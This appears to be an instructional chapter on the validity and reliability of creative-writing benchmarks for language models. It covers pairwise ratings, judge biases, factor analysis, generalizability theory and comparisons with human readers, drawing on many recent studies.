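Many leaderboards avoid the problem of combining ratings by having judges choose the better of two texts. The Elo system converts these choices into scores, using the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model but in different units. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning a comparison, and a 200-point lead means a 76% chance.

Both systems assume that each model has a single strength that holds against every opponent. A designer can check this assumption. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should beat C about 76% of the time. Differences between genres can break this pattern. Suppose a third of the prompts ask for horror, a third for comedy and a third for romance. From best to worst, the models rank A, B, C in horror, B, C, A in comedy, and C, A, B in romance. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds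 of the time. All three get the same rating, even though someone who wants a horror story should choose A.

A win rate also counts every win equally, whatever its margin. A model that narrowly wins 60 of 100 comparisons and loses the other 40 with unreadable stories has a win rate of 60%, but many users would prefer its opponent.

A win rate also averages over readers with different tastes. For *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people judged each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests. They often disagreed, and for some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A 50% win rate can therefore mean that nobody saw much difference between two stories, or that half the readers strongly preferred one and half the other.

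The order in which answers are shown also affects LLM judges. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed opponent, showing every pair in both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so putting every system's answer before the opponent's would still bias comparisons between systems. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of this bias but requires twice as many judgments.

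### One overall impression or several qualities

A judge using a rubric with five headings might form one impression of a story and repeat it under every heading with small variations, so the five ratings may not measure five different things.

Correlations give a first indication of whether craft and originality are distinct in the judge's ratings. Suppose the designer splits each of the example benchmark's two ratings into three questions, such as questions about sentences, structure and point of view for craft. If the two are distinct, scores on the craft questions should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on the originality questions. If all six scores correlate equally, the judge probably based them on a single impression.

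A latent factor model formalizes this comparison. It explains many observed scores by a smaller number of unobserved factors:

x = Lf + e

Here *x* is the list of a story's observed ratings, and *f* is the story's standing on each factor. *L* contains the loadings, which are how strongly each rating depends on each factor, and *e* is the part specific to each rating, including error. With standardized ratings and only one factor, the correlation between two ratings is the product of their loadings. If all six questions have a loading of 0.9 on one overall impression, every pair should correlate at 0.81. If the craft questions correlate at 0.81 with each other but at 0.40 with the originality questions, one factor can't reproduce these correlations and the designer needs two.

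In an exploratory factor analysis, the program estimates the loadings freely, while in a confirmatory one, researchers fix some of them at zero in advance to test a theory. The example benchmark's original two ratings would be too few for either, because they have only one correlation between them, which isn't enough to distinguish one factor from two.

In *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026) used confirmatory analysis on a rubric that an LLM judge applied to other models' answers. The rubric had nine dimensions, such as content quality and memory integration, with six questions each. They also computed Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the answers to a dimension's questions rise and fall together. In an early version, alpha was 0.01 for one dimension and 0.03 for another, so the average of either dimension's six questions had almost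 no common meaning. After several rounds of rewriting, alpha ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. This is good evidence that the questions within each dimension belong together, but showing that the nine dimensions differ from each other would require comparing them.

#### A factor can be model size in disguise

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied latent factor models to benchmark results to separate language models' capabilities from their scores. The data covered 4,395 language models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult problems ranging from parsing logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. None of the tasks is creative writing, but the method would work the same way on story ratings.

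In a standard five-factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. This factor also correlated with the number of parameters in each language model, so Kearns suspected that it largely reflected model size. Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities model" in which size can influence the capabilities, and scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In this version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

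Kearns credits the improvement to separating size from capability. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and the three new factors still correlate with size. Story benchmarks could have a similar problem, because LLM judges often give most stories a 7 or an 8. When scores bunch near the top of a scale, the number of factors can depend on how the analyst handles the bunching.

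*AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a factor analysis of six creative domains in which one factor explained 81.5% of the variance between models, with loadings from 0.87 to 0.94. The result held when the researchers analyzed formula-scored and LLM-judged tasks separately, so one judge's taste can't explain it, but general capability could. Kearns describes an earlier study of 591 models in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in ordinary benchmarks, which included no creative tasks. To call the *AGC-Bench* factor creativity, researchers would have to show that it differs from the one behind mathematics and reading.

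The two ratings in the example benchmark have a similar problem. If craft and originality correlate across the 20 models, the judges may be repeating one impression, or strong models may do both things well. The edit tests can help distinguish these explanations, because readers confirmed that the craft edits left originality unchanged. Suppose those edits still lowered the originality rating by 0.5 points, more than the 0.4 points lost when an edit removed the story's unusual idea. That would be strong evidence that craft influences the judges' originality ratings.

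### Repetition that single-story ratings miss

The judges rate each story alone, so no method of combining their ratings can reveal that a model keeps writing the same story. Measuring variety requires comparing the stories with each other.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) asks a model the same thing ten times and counts the different answers. Two answers count as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so changing the characters' names in a story doesn't make it new. The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small model on 1,000 of them to make the same judgment. On the other 100 pairs, it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, or 71% according to the appendix. At either rate, the counts could contain a good deal of error.

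The benchmark also has a measure that combines variety with quality. It assumes that a user who has read one answer asks for another with probability *p*, which the researchers set at 0.8. An answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing, and a new one is worth its quality rating *u*:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × (u_i if answer i is new, otherwise 0)

With ten answers (k = 10), a model that writes the same 8-point story every time gets 1.8. A model that writes ten different 8-point stories gets 8, and one that writes ten different 4-point stories gets 4. An average of single ratings would give the first two models 8 and the third 4.

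Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,100 prompts. GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers in ten tries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Small models often gave more. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 gave 5.7, while the 27-billion-parameter version gave 3.0. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most, at 6.7, but its utility was lower than GPT-4o's because so many of its answers were poor.

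For a human baseline, eight of the researchers each answered 100 of the prompts. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly, they gave eight different names, including Oolong and Greg, while three of five sample answers from GPT-4o were Silver Mist or Silvermist. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since one person asked the same question eight times would probably repeat some answers too. When the models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, their answers were about as varied as those of the eight people. A variety score therefore depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. Many of the prompts, such as a request to name a capital city in Africa, also have little to do with creative writing.

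Jiang and colleagues measured repetition with embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning used to calculate semantic distance. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request typically came from about eight models.

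In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that these figures lack a suitable comparison. The only reference Jiang and colleagues had given for the scale was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is close to 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore examined pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8.

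The critique reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The best-known example may understate the repetition. Jiang and colleagues described the answers to "Write a metaphor about time" as two visual clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in answers from 43 of the original study's models, and it found a river in 90% of the answers and weaving in 3%. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. There is still no human baseline, so nobody knows how often people would write about rivers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowdworkers but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

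The example benchmark has three stories per model for each prompt, so its designer can count how many of the three have different central ideas. That count would miss repetition across prompts, such as a dead wife who appears in one story for every prompt, so the designer also has readers label recurring characters and plots across all 120 stories. The designer reports the variety figures separately from the main score because the interpretation statement covers skill "in one attempt". These figures matter much more to someone who needs a new bedtime story every night than to someone who needs a single story.

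### How much of the score is chance

Model A leads Model B by 7.4 to 7.1 on the average of originality and craft. The lead might shrink or reverse with other prompts, other judges or new stories. Researchers can use generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, to estimate how much each of these sources contributes to the error in a score. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the theory addresses how far a score from one set of conditions generalizes to other conditions the researcher would consider equally acceptable.

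The theory begins with a choice of what to measure. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of a Chinese-language exam, that is the students' work. For a leaderboard it is the models, and the prompts and judges are sources of error. The analyst then divides the variance of the ratings into components. In the example benchmark, each data point is one judge's average rating of the three stories that a model wrote for a prompt. The invented components are:

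- **Models, 0.30.** Some models score higher than others across all prompts and judges. This is the variance that the ranking is supposed to reflect.
- **Model by prompt, 0.24.** Model A does unusually well on certain prompts and badly on others. Luck also enters here, because both judges rate the same three stories, and a lucky story raises both ratings.
- **Model by judge, 0.06.** One judge likes Model A's writing more than the other judge does.
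- **Residual, 0.60.** This covers everything else, including judges who would give the same story a different rating on another day.

Some prompts also lead every model to write better stories, and some judges score every model more harshly. These differences don't affect a ranking, because all the models get the same prompts and judges. They would matter if the designer set a passing score of 7, since a harsh pair of judges could then fail every model.

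The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in final scores that comes from stable differences between models. Averaging over *n_p* prompts and *n_j* judges shrinks each source of error by the number of times the benchmark samples it:

coefficient = V_m / (V_m + V_mp/n_p + V_mj/n_j + V_res/(n_p × n_j))

With 40 prompts and two judges, the three error terms are 0.24/40 = 0.006, 0.06/2 = 0.030 and 0.60/80 = 0.0075. They add up to an error variance of 0.0435, so the coefficient is 0.30/0.3435, or 0.87. The smallest difference between two models that the benchmark can reliably detect is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0435), or 0.58 points.

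| Prompts | Judges | Coefficient | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 80 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Doubling the number of judges reduces error more than doubling the number of prompts, even though both double the number of ratings. This is because the model-by-judge term is the largest source of error, and adding prompts doesn't reduce it. A score from two judges with unlimited prompts would still be less accurate than one from four judges with 40 prompts.

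Even with a coefficient of 0.87, Model A's 0.3-point lead is only about half the smallest lead the benchmark can detect. Detecting a 0.3-point lead with 40 prompts would require 14 judges. The designer should therefore report A and B as tied.

#### What the coefficient depends on

The calculation treats the two judges as a sample from all suitable judges. If the designer claims only that the ranking reflects these two judges' ratings, their disagreements about particular models no longer count as error, and the coefficient for the same ratings rises to 0.96. The example benchmark's argument is about all suitable judges, so 0.87 is the right figure.

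The coefficient also depends on which models are in the pool. If the designer keeps only the six best models and the variance among them is 0.03, the error variance stays at 0.0435 and the coefficient falls to 0.41. A benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones well can therefore be nearly useless for choosing between the top two, which is what most buyers want to do. The full pool of 20 models is also a small sample, so even if the error variance were known exactly, a 95% confidence interval for its coefficient would run from about 0.78 to 0.94.

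Linn (1993), in *Educational Assessment*, reviewed performance assessments in history, mathematics, science, law and medicine and found that adding tasks helped more than adding trained raters. This seems to contradict the advice to add judges, but the number of tasks explains much of the difference. A student may write only two essays, whereas a model can write hundreds of stories. If the example benchmark had two prompts and two judges, its coefficient would be 0.50. Doubling the prompts would raise it to 0.65 and doubling the judges to 0.59, which matches the pattern Linn found. Human raters also train together on one scoring guide, which reduces their disagreements, so adding raters helps less.

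#### A published study of judge error

Anand analyzed 350,000 ratings by LLM judges in this way. For each of three public benchmarks, 42 systems answered a sample of the prompts, and nine judges scored each answer three times from 0 to 5. The prompts were general requests to chatbots, so the results apply only roughly to fiction.

With one judge, adding prompts can't raise the coefficient above V_m / (V_m + V_mj), which is 0.83 in the example benchmark. With the six current judges in the study, Anand's ceilings ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the three public benchmarks and a fourth set of prompts chosen to separate the systems. With all nine judges, including an old one and a deliberately weak one, they fell to between 0.60 and 0.79. A coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judges were used.

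The invented example generously assumes that differences between models account for a quarter of the variance in the four components above. On two of Anand's public benchmarks, differences between systems made up less than 5% of all the variance in ratings, although that total also includes differences in the difficulty of prompts and the harshness of judges. Anand then collected 60 improvements that published papers had reported on rating scales. The median improvement was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, while the smallest detectable difference with 30 prompts and one judge was between 0.58 and 1.24 points. All 17 of the improvements reported on MT-Bench, one of the public benchmarks, were too small to detect on that benchmark.

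Asking judges to choose between two answers worked much better than asking them for ratings. The ceiling for one judge rose to 0.99, because the judges largely agreed about which systems won most often. That estimate comes from only 11 systems, but even the low end of its 95% interval, 0.93, is about as high as the best ceiling for ratings. However, 70% of 53 published improvements in win rate were still too small for one judge to detect, even with the order of answers balanced. Switching from ratings to comparisons also removes the separate scores for craft and originality, unless the judge makes a separate choice for each.

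Measuring how consistent a judge is with itself requires repeated ratings. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times and attributed 44.7% of the variance to the judges' own inconsistency. Anand nearly missed this kind of error because the service that passed requests to the judges at first returned stored copies of their earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

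### When all the judges share a bias

In generalizability theory, a difference between models counts as real if it persists across prompts and judges. A bias that every judge shares also persists, so it is included in the 0.30 for models and not in the error. In Messick's terms, this bias adds construct-irrelevant variance, which is then mistaken for differences in skill.

The edit tests found such a bias in the example benchmark, where rewriting a story in fancier language raised its overall rating by half a point. Suppose that some models write more ornately than others, that ornateness is unrelated to skill, and that it accounts for 0.12 of the 0.30. The coefficient is still 0.87, but only 0.18/0.3435, or 52%, of the variance in scores reflects skill. Adding two more judges with the same bias makes the ranking more repeatable, raising the coefficient to 0.92, but the share due to skill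 rises only to 55%, and the other 45% is still error or ornateness.

Consistency within a rubric can mislead in the same way. Tool use, one of the dimensions that Doleh and colleagues examined, had an acceptable alpha of 0.76 before any revision. But the judge was marking models down for not using tools in trials where the researchers had given them none. Scores on all the questions agreed because they contained this same error.

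Some methods that make judges agree may also make them share mistakes. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) describes a creativity scorer that extracts evidence from a response and then gives the same evidence to four LLM judges. The judges' scores varied less than with other methods, which the paper attributes to the shared evidence. But if the extraction step misses a joke, all four judges will miss it too, and their agreement will wrongly seem to confirm the score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes the same point, that "agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion," about tests in which programs simulate users.

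The designer can look for a shared bias by changing the feature that might cause it. To test for a bias toward style, a language model can rewrite all 2,400 stories in the same plain style, keeping their plots intact, and the judges can rate them again. If the variance between models drops from 0.30 to 0.18, style accounted for the difference. Some of that drop could reflect real differences in craft, which includes control of language, because the rewriting would also flatten good prose. But the rewriting leaves every idea in place, so if it changes the ranking for originality, the judges were rewarding style when they rated originality.

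## Comparing the scores with human judgments and other measures

Rewriting stories in a plain style exposes a bias toward ornate prose, but the designer has to suspect that bias to test for it. To find biases that nobody suspected, the designer has to compare the scores with measures that don't depend on the same judges. These comparisons provide the convergent and discriminant evidence for the external aspect of validity in Messick's theory. The first comparison is with readers' opinions, because the interpretation and use statement defines originality by the judgment of adults who regularly read short fiction.

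### Which readers to ask

Psychologists often measure creativity by asking experts to judge it. In the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, several experts rate products from their own field, and their collective judgment serves as the measure. The technique sets no specific criteria, which suits fiction because no definition of creativity works for every story. But the results depend on who counts as an expert. In 2008, James Kaufman and colleagues found that novices' ratings of poems matched experts' ratings poorly.

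The choice of raters can reverse a result. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) had 60 people and 60 language models write five-sentence stories around cue words such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Three groups then rated the stories' creativity out of 5.

| Raters | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
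| Two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| 96 members of the public | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Three LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The LLM judges' rankings tended to agree with the public's and reverse the experts', so a designer could conclude either that the judges work or that they get the order backwards, depending on which group was used for comparison. The LLM judges also agreed with each other more closely than the people in either human group did, but that consistency isn't evidence that they were right.

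Ismayilzada and colleagues tried to explain the split by relating the ratings to features of the stories. Experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed more in meaning from others with the same cues, while the public and the LLM judges gave higher ratings to stories that used a larger number of different words. But the analysis didn't control for who had written each story. The machine stories were wordier and more alike, so a group that preferred human stories for any reason would have shown the same pattern as the experts. The experts also guessed the author correctly 94% of the time, and may have marked down stories they recognized as machine-written.

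*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found a similar split with many more readers. When researchers gave the models only a prompt, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing had about an eightfold preference for human excerpts on quality, while 516 college-educated general readers leaned toward the models' excerpts. Agreement about quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. The general readers' average preference is therefore a poor guide to what any one of them would like.

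The example benchmark's claim is about regular readers of short fiction, who differ from both groups. They know the form better than the general public, but most haven't studied writing, and these studies don't show which group they would agree with. The designer therefore recruits raters who have read at least ten short stories for pleasure in the past year, and asks a few professional editors to rate some of the same stories. If the readers and editors rank the models differently, the designer should publish both rankings, because an average wouldn't reflect either group's taste.

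### How many readers each story needs

Individual readers disagree so much that a judge can look worse than it is. Suppose that two regular readers' ratings of a story's craft correlate at only 0.20. The reliability of an average over *k* readers is

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two readers. Ten readers give a reliability of 0.71, and two give 0.33. A judge's correlation with an average can't be expected to exceed the square root of that reliability, so a judge that perfectly predicted the opinion of all regular readers would correlate at about 0.85 with the average of ten of them, but at only 0.58 with the average of two.

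Averaging people's ratings can also make a judge look better than a person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of LLM judges on software tasks, found that when raters disagree, pooling their ratings into a single label often makes judges appear to match or surpass humans. In the example, one reader correlates at 0.20 with another reader but at 0.37 with the average of nine others, because averaging removes much of the noise. A judge that correlates at 0.30 with that average would seem better than a reader when compared with the 0.20, but it would predict the average less well than a typical reader, who correlates with it at 0.37.

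The designer picks 240 stories, 12 from each model, and has ten readers rate each one for originality and craft without knowing which model wrote it. At three minutes per story, this takes 120 hours of reading. The designer then publishes how well one reader's ratings predict those of the other nine, alongside how well the judges' scores predict the readers' ratings.

### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

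In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) gave experts written criteria, whereas Amabile's technique lets experts use their own. They worked with eight experts in creative writing to turn the four dimensions of the Torrance test of creative thinking (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration) into 14 yes-or-no questions about a story. Ten other experts used the questions to assess 48 stories averaging 1,400 words, with three experts per story.

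In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts judged that stories by professional authors passed 84.7% of the tests, while machine stories passed between 9% (ChatGPT) and 30% (Claude 1.3). The experts agreed moderately on single questions (0.41, where 0 is chance agreement) and more closely on how many tests a story passed (a correlation of 0.69). When the researchers gave the questions to three language models, the models' answers had almost no correlation with the experts'.

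These results describe the models of 2023, and models have since become better writers. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing 82.7% of the time when the models were given examples in a prompt, but preferred the models' writing 62.2% of the time after researchers fine-tuned them on high-quality books. This improvement weakens one argument for the Torrance-style test. The large gap between the scores of professionals and models was evidence that the test could tell good fiction from bad, but a small gap today could mean either that the test had failed or that the models had caught up.

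Researchers have also tried to improve the judging. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) proposed automating the test by scoring each text relative to a high-quality reference text. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had judges compare short Persian literary texts with references. But the verdicts depended heavily on which reference the judges used, and the method was less reliable than rating each text alone. Adding published stories to the judge's prompt is one possible repair for the originality rating, and a designer who tries it should therefore test several sets of stories.

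### Two hundred stories rated on eleven dimensions

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, by Alessandro Tutone, Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi, is the most detailed recent comparison for short fiction. They took 100 human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each. They collected 441 sets of ratings from 115 people. The LLM judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, rated each dimension in a separate prompt so that its rating of a story's fluency wouldn't affect its rating of the story's originality. All ratings run from 1 to 5.

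| Dimension | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
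| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

On nine of the 11 dimensions, the judge's scores favored the machine stories by more than people's scores did. Creativity is an exception, since people scored the machine stories 0.11 points higher than the human stories and the judge scored them 0.10 higher. That was the largest lead the judge could give, because it scored the human stories 4.90 out of 5.

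Tutone and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to test whether the judge and the people rated the same stories highly, which average ratings don't show. This correlation is the share of story pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, with an adjustment for ties. The researchers could use only the human stories, because the judge had given every machine story the same rating on several dimensions. The correlation was 0.23 for creativity. Without ties, that would mean the judge and the people put about 62% of pairs in the same order. The correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the 11 dimensions, and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity ratings also tracked elaboration most closely, while people's tracked novelty, originality, surprise and value more.

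#### The Creativity Index

The study also tested formulas, including the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording doesn't appear in a huge collection of web text. For each length *L* from 5 to 12, the program finds the share of the text's words that aren't part of any sequence of *L* or more words that matches the collection. It then adds up the eight shares, so a text with no matches gets 8.

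Across all 200 stories, the index had a correlation of 0.07 with people's creativity ratings and no more than 0.11 with any other dimension. The index responds to wording, so a story about a familiar character, such as a widowed lighthouse keeper, would score highly if its phrasing were new. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) cites another 2026 finding that the novelty of word sequences doesn't match experts' evaluations of creativity. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, did no better. Its strongest correlation with people's ratings was −0.23, for effectiveness, meaning that readers tended to rate more predictable stories as slightly more effective.

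#### What limits these results

The judge was an open-weight model from 2024, and stronger judges might do better. Its ratings also bunched at the top of the scale. The 100 human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, so they lost only about ten points between them, and most must have been tied or nearly tied. Such a judge can't rank stories well even if it responds to the right qualities. LLM ratings can also be too low. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), when plots had to score at least 4 for both logic and originality, LLM ratings identified only 3 of 150 creative plots. A designer can deal with both problems by having the judge compare stories in pairs.

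Each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.20, even a perfect judge would correlate with the average human rating at only about 0.60. Noise in the ratings can't explain the judge's correlation of 0.01 for surprise, but it means that 0.23 for creativity understates how well the judge predicts readers in general. It is a weaker explanation for the Creativity Index's correlation of 0.07. With 200 stories, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.21, and even the top of that range would imply a correlation of only about 0.35 with a perfectly reliable average.

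The comparison between human and machine stories is weaker still, because the two sets were written from different prompts. Also, 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in Italian. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so raters who read that version were reading a machine's prose in both sets. That may be one reason people found the sets so hard to tell apart.

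### Judges that agree better with people

Several 2026 studies report closer agreement between models and experts, mostly in judging ideas. In *InsightPro* (2026), a study of systems that propose scientific research, three experts scored 72 ideas on six dimensions. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59, and the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared pairs of research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. That test had only ten pairs, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's agreement with the experts runs from 54% to 80%.

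*Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) used the Alternative Uses Test. Ratings by its judge, Qwen3.6-27B, correlated with the average of two people's ratings at 0.57 to 0.64, depending on the quality rated. The two people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.67 to 0.84. The judge's correlations were lower even though an average is easier to predict than either person's ratings alone.

Scorers trained on human ratings can do better on this kind of task. *Using Poly-Encoders for Computationally Efficient Automated Creativity Assessment* (2026) describes earlier models that reached a correlation of 0.81 after training on about 27,000 answers to the Alternative Uses Test. LitBench's trained reward models also beat its untrained judges. But a scorer trained on one group's ratings learns that group's taste, so training makes the choice of raters more important.

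Agreement about literary texts is lower. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which covered just 15 long stories, reports a correlation between automatic and human scores of 0.55 overall but only 0.38 for style and creativity. Modarres and colleagues tested seven judges, including GPT-5, on 200 Persian texts that five people had rated. The average correlation with the human ratings was about 0.40 for originality and 0.07 for attractiveness. For overall creativity, it was 0.34 on human texts and 0.20 on machine texts. Giving the judges examples, combining their votes, and having them debate did not consistently improve the results.

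Newer models don't always agree more closely with human ratings than older ones. In *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*, Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026) had two models rate 997 human stories that four people had already rated. The Kendall correlation with the human ratings was 0.29 for the older model, GPT-3.5, and 0.15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tutone and colleagues' figure for creativity, 0.23, falls between these.

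Ideas may be easier to judge than stories, since a proposal can be good even if the prose is flat. But the strength of the judges may also explain part of the difference. In *InsightPro*, agreement with the experts rose with the strength of the judge, starting at 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B. The judges in the Persian study and in the two studies that used Kendall correlations were all weaker than GPT-6 Astra. The designer of a story benchmark can't assume that agreement will also reach 0.59 for fiction, and should test the strongest available judge before concluding that no model can judge stories well enough.

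### Do judges prefer machine writing, or their own?

Tutone and colleagues' Llama judge preferred machine writing in general. They describe this as a self-preference bias, but none of the five models that wrote the stories was a Llama model. Haim and colleagues observed something closer to self-preference, since GPT-3.5 never rated its own stories below 3 out of 5 but often rated human stories lower than that.

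One possible cause is that judges favor predictable text. The Llama judge tended to rate stories lower on all 11 dimensions when they were less predictable to it. Post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to be a helpful assistant, makes a model's own writing more predictable. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that post-training barely changed how much judges favored predictable writing, at least in the small models it tested.

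A judge's preference for models from its own developer can change the ranking, while a preference for all machine writing does little harm if it raises every model's score equally. Suppose that the developer of Judge 1 also made four of the 20 models in the example benchmark. Judge 1 gives those four an average of 7.6 and the other 16 an average of 6.9, a gap of 0.7. Judge 2 gives them 7.2 and 6.8, a gap of 0.4. Either Judge 1 overrates the four models by 0.3 points or Judge 2 underrates them, and we can't tell which from the two judges' scores alone. If the readers' scores, on the same scale, also show a gap of about 0.4, Judge 1 is probably the biased one. Averaging the two judges' scores would then leave half of the excess, 0.15 points, in the published score.

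### Does the score measure writing or general ability?

Even if a benchmark's scores agree with readers' judgments, general capability remains one of the designer's rival explanations for a high score. Schapiro and colleagues examined this problem with four short tests that researchers use as measures of creativity.

- The **Divergent Association Task** asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible. The score is 100 times the average semantic distance between pairs of words.
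- The **Conditional Divergent Association Task** adds a cue, such as "rock", to which every noun must relate.
- The **Parallel Association Chain Evaluation** asks for chains of 20 words, each suggested by the one before, and measures how far the chain travels.
- The **Remote Associates Test** gives three words and asks for one that links them. For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese".

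The first three are semantic-distance tests that a program can score without human raters. This also makes the Divergent Association Task easy to game. A simple greedy algorithm, which no one would call creative, scored 94.1 by choosing the best available word at each step based on distance. People averaged 78.4 and language models 81.1. Even for people, the evidence that the task measures creativity is indirect. The task correlates at 0.32 to 0.51 with the Alternative Uses Test, which correlates at about 0.2 with self-reported creative achievement. If the task were related to creative achievement only through that test, the two would correlate at only about 0.1.

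#### Validity and specificity

Schapiro and colleagues gave the tests to 55 language models and compared the results with benchmark scores. They define a test's *validity* as its plain correlation with a benchmark, a much narrower meaning than Messick's. To get its *specificity*, they first predict the benchmark scores from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They subtract the predictions and correlate the test with what remains. With *X* for the test, *Y* for the benchmark and *g* for general capability, this equals

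specificity = (r_XY − r_Xg × r_Yg) / √(1 − r_Yg²)

Each cell below gives validity, then specificity. The last two columns are measures of how varied a model's answers are.

| Test | Arena | EQ-Bench | Mazur | Artificial Hivemind | NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent Association | 0.49, 0.39 | 0.76, 0.53 | 0.61, 0.68 | 0.30, −0.01 | 0.06, 0.08 |
| Conditional version | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.29, 0.39 | 0.25, 0.31 | 0.25, 0.25 |
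| Association chains | 0.71, 0.41 | 0.71, 0.30 | 0.76, 0.52 | −0.05, 0.07 | 0.10, 0.17 |
| Remote Associates | 0.62, 0.15 | 0.44, 0.08 | 0.51, 0.28 | −0.24, −0.12 | −0.02, −0.01 |

Scores on the Remote Associates Test correlate with creative writing, but none of the three correlations remains statistically significant after the researchers control for general capability. The Divergent Association Task is the only test with significant validity and specificity on all three writing benchmarks, which is surprising because a trivial algorithm can beat it. Its correlation of 0.68 with Mazur's benchmark comes from at most 21 models, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.86.

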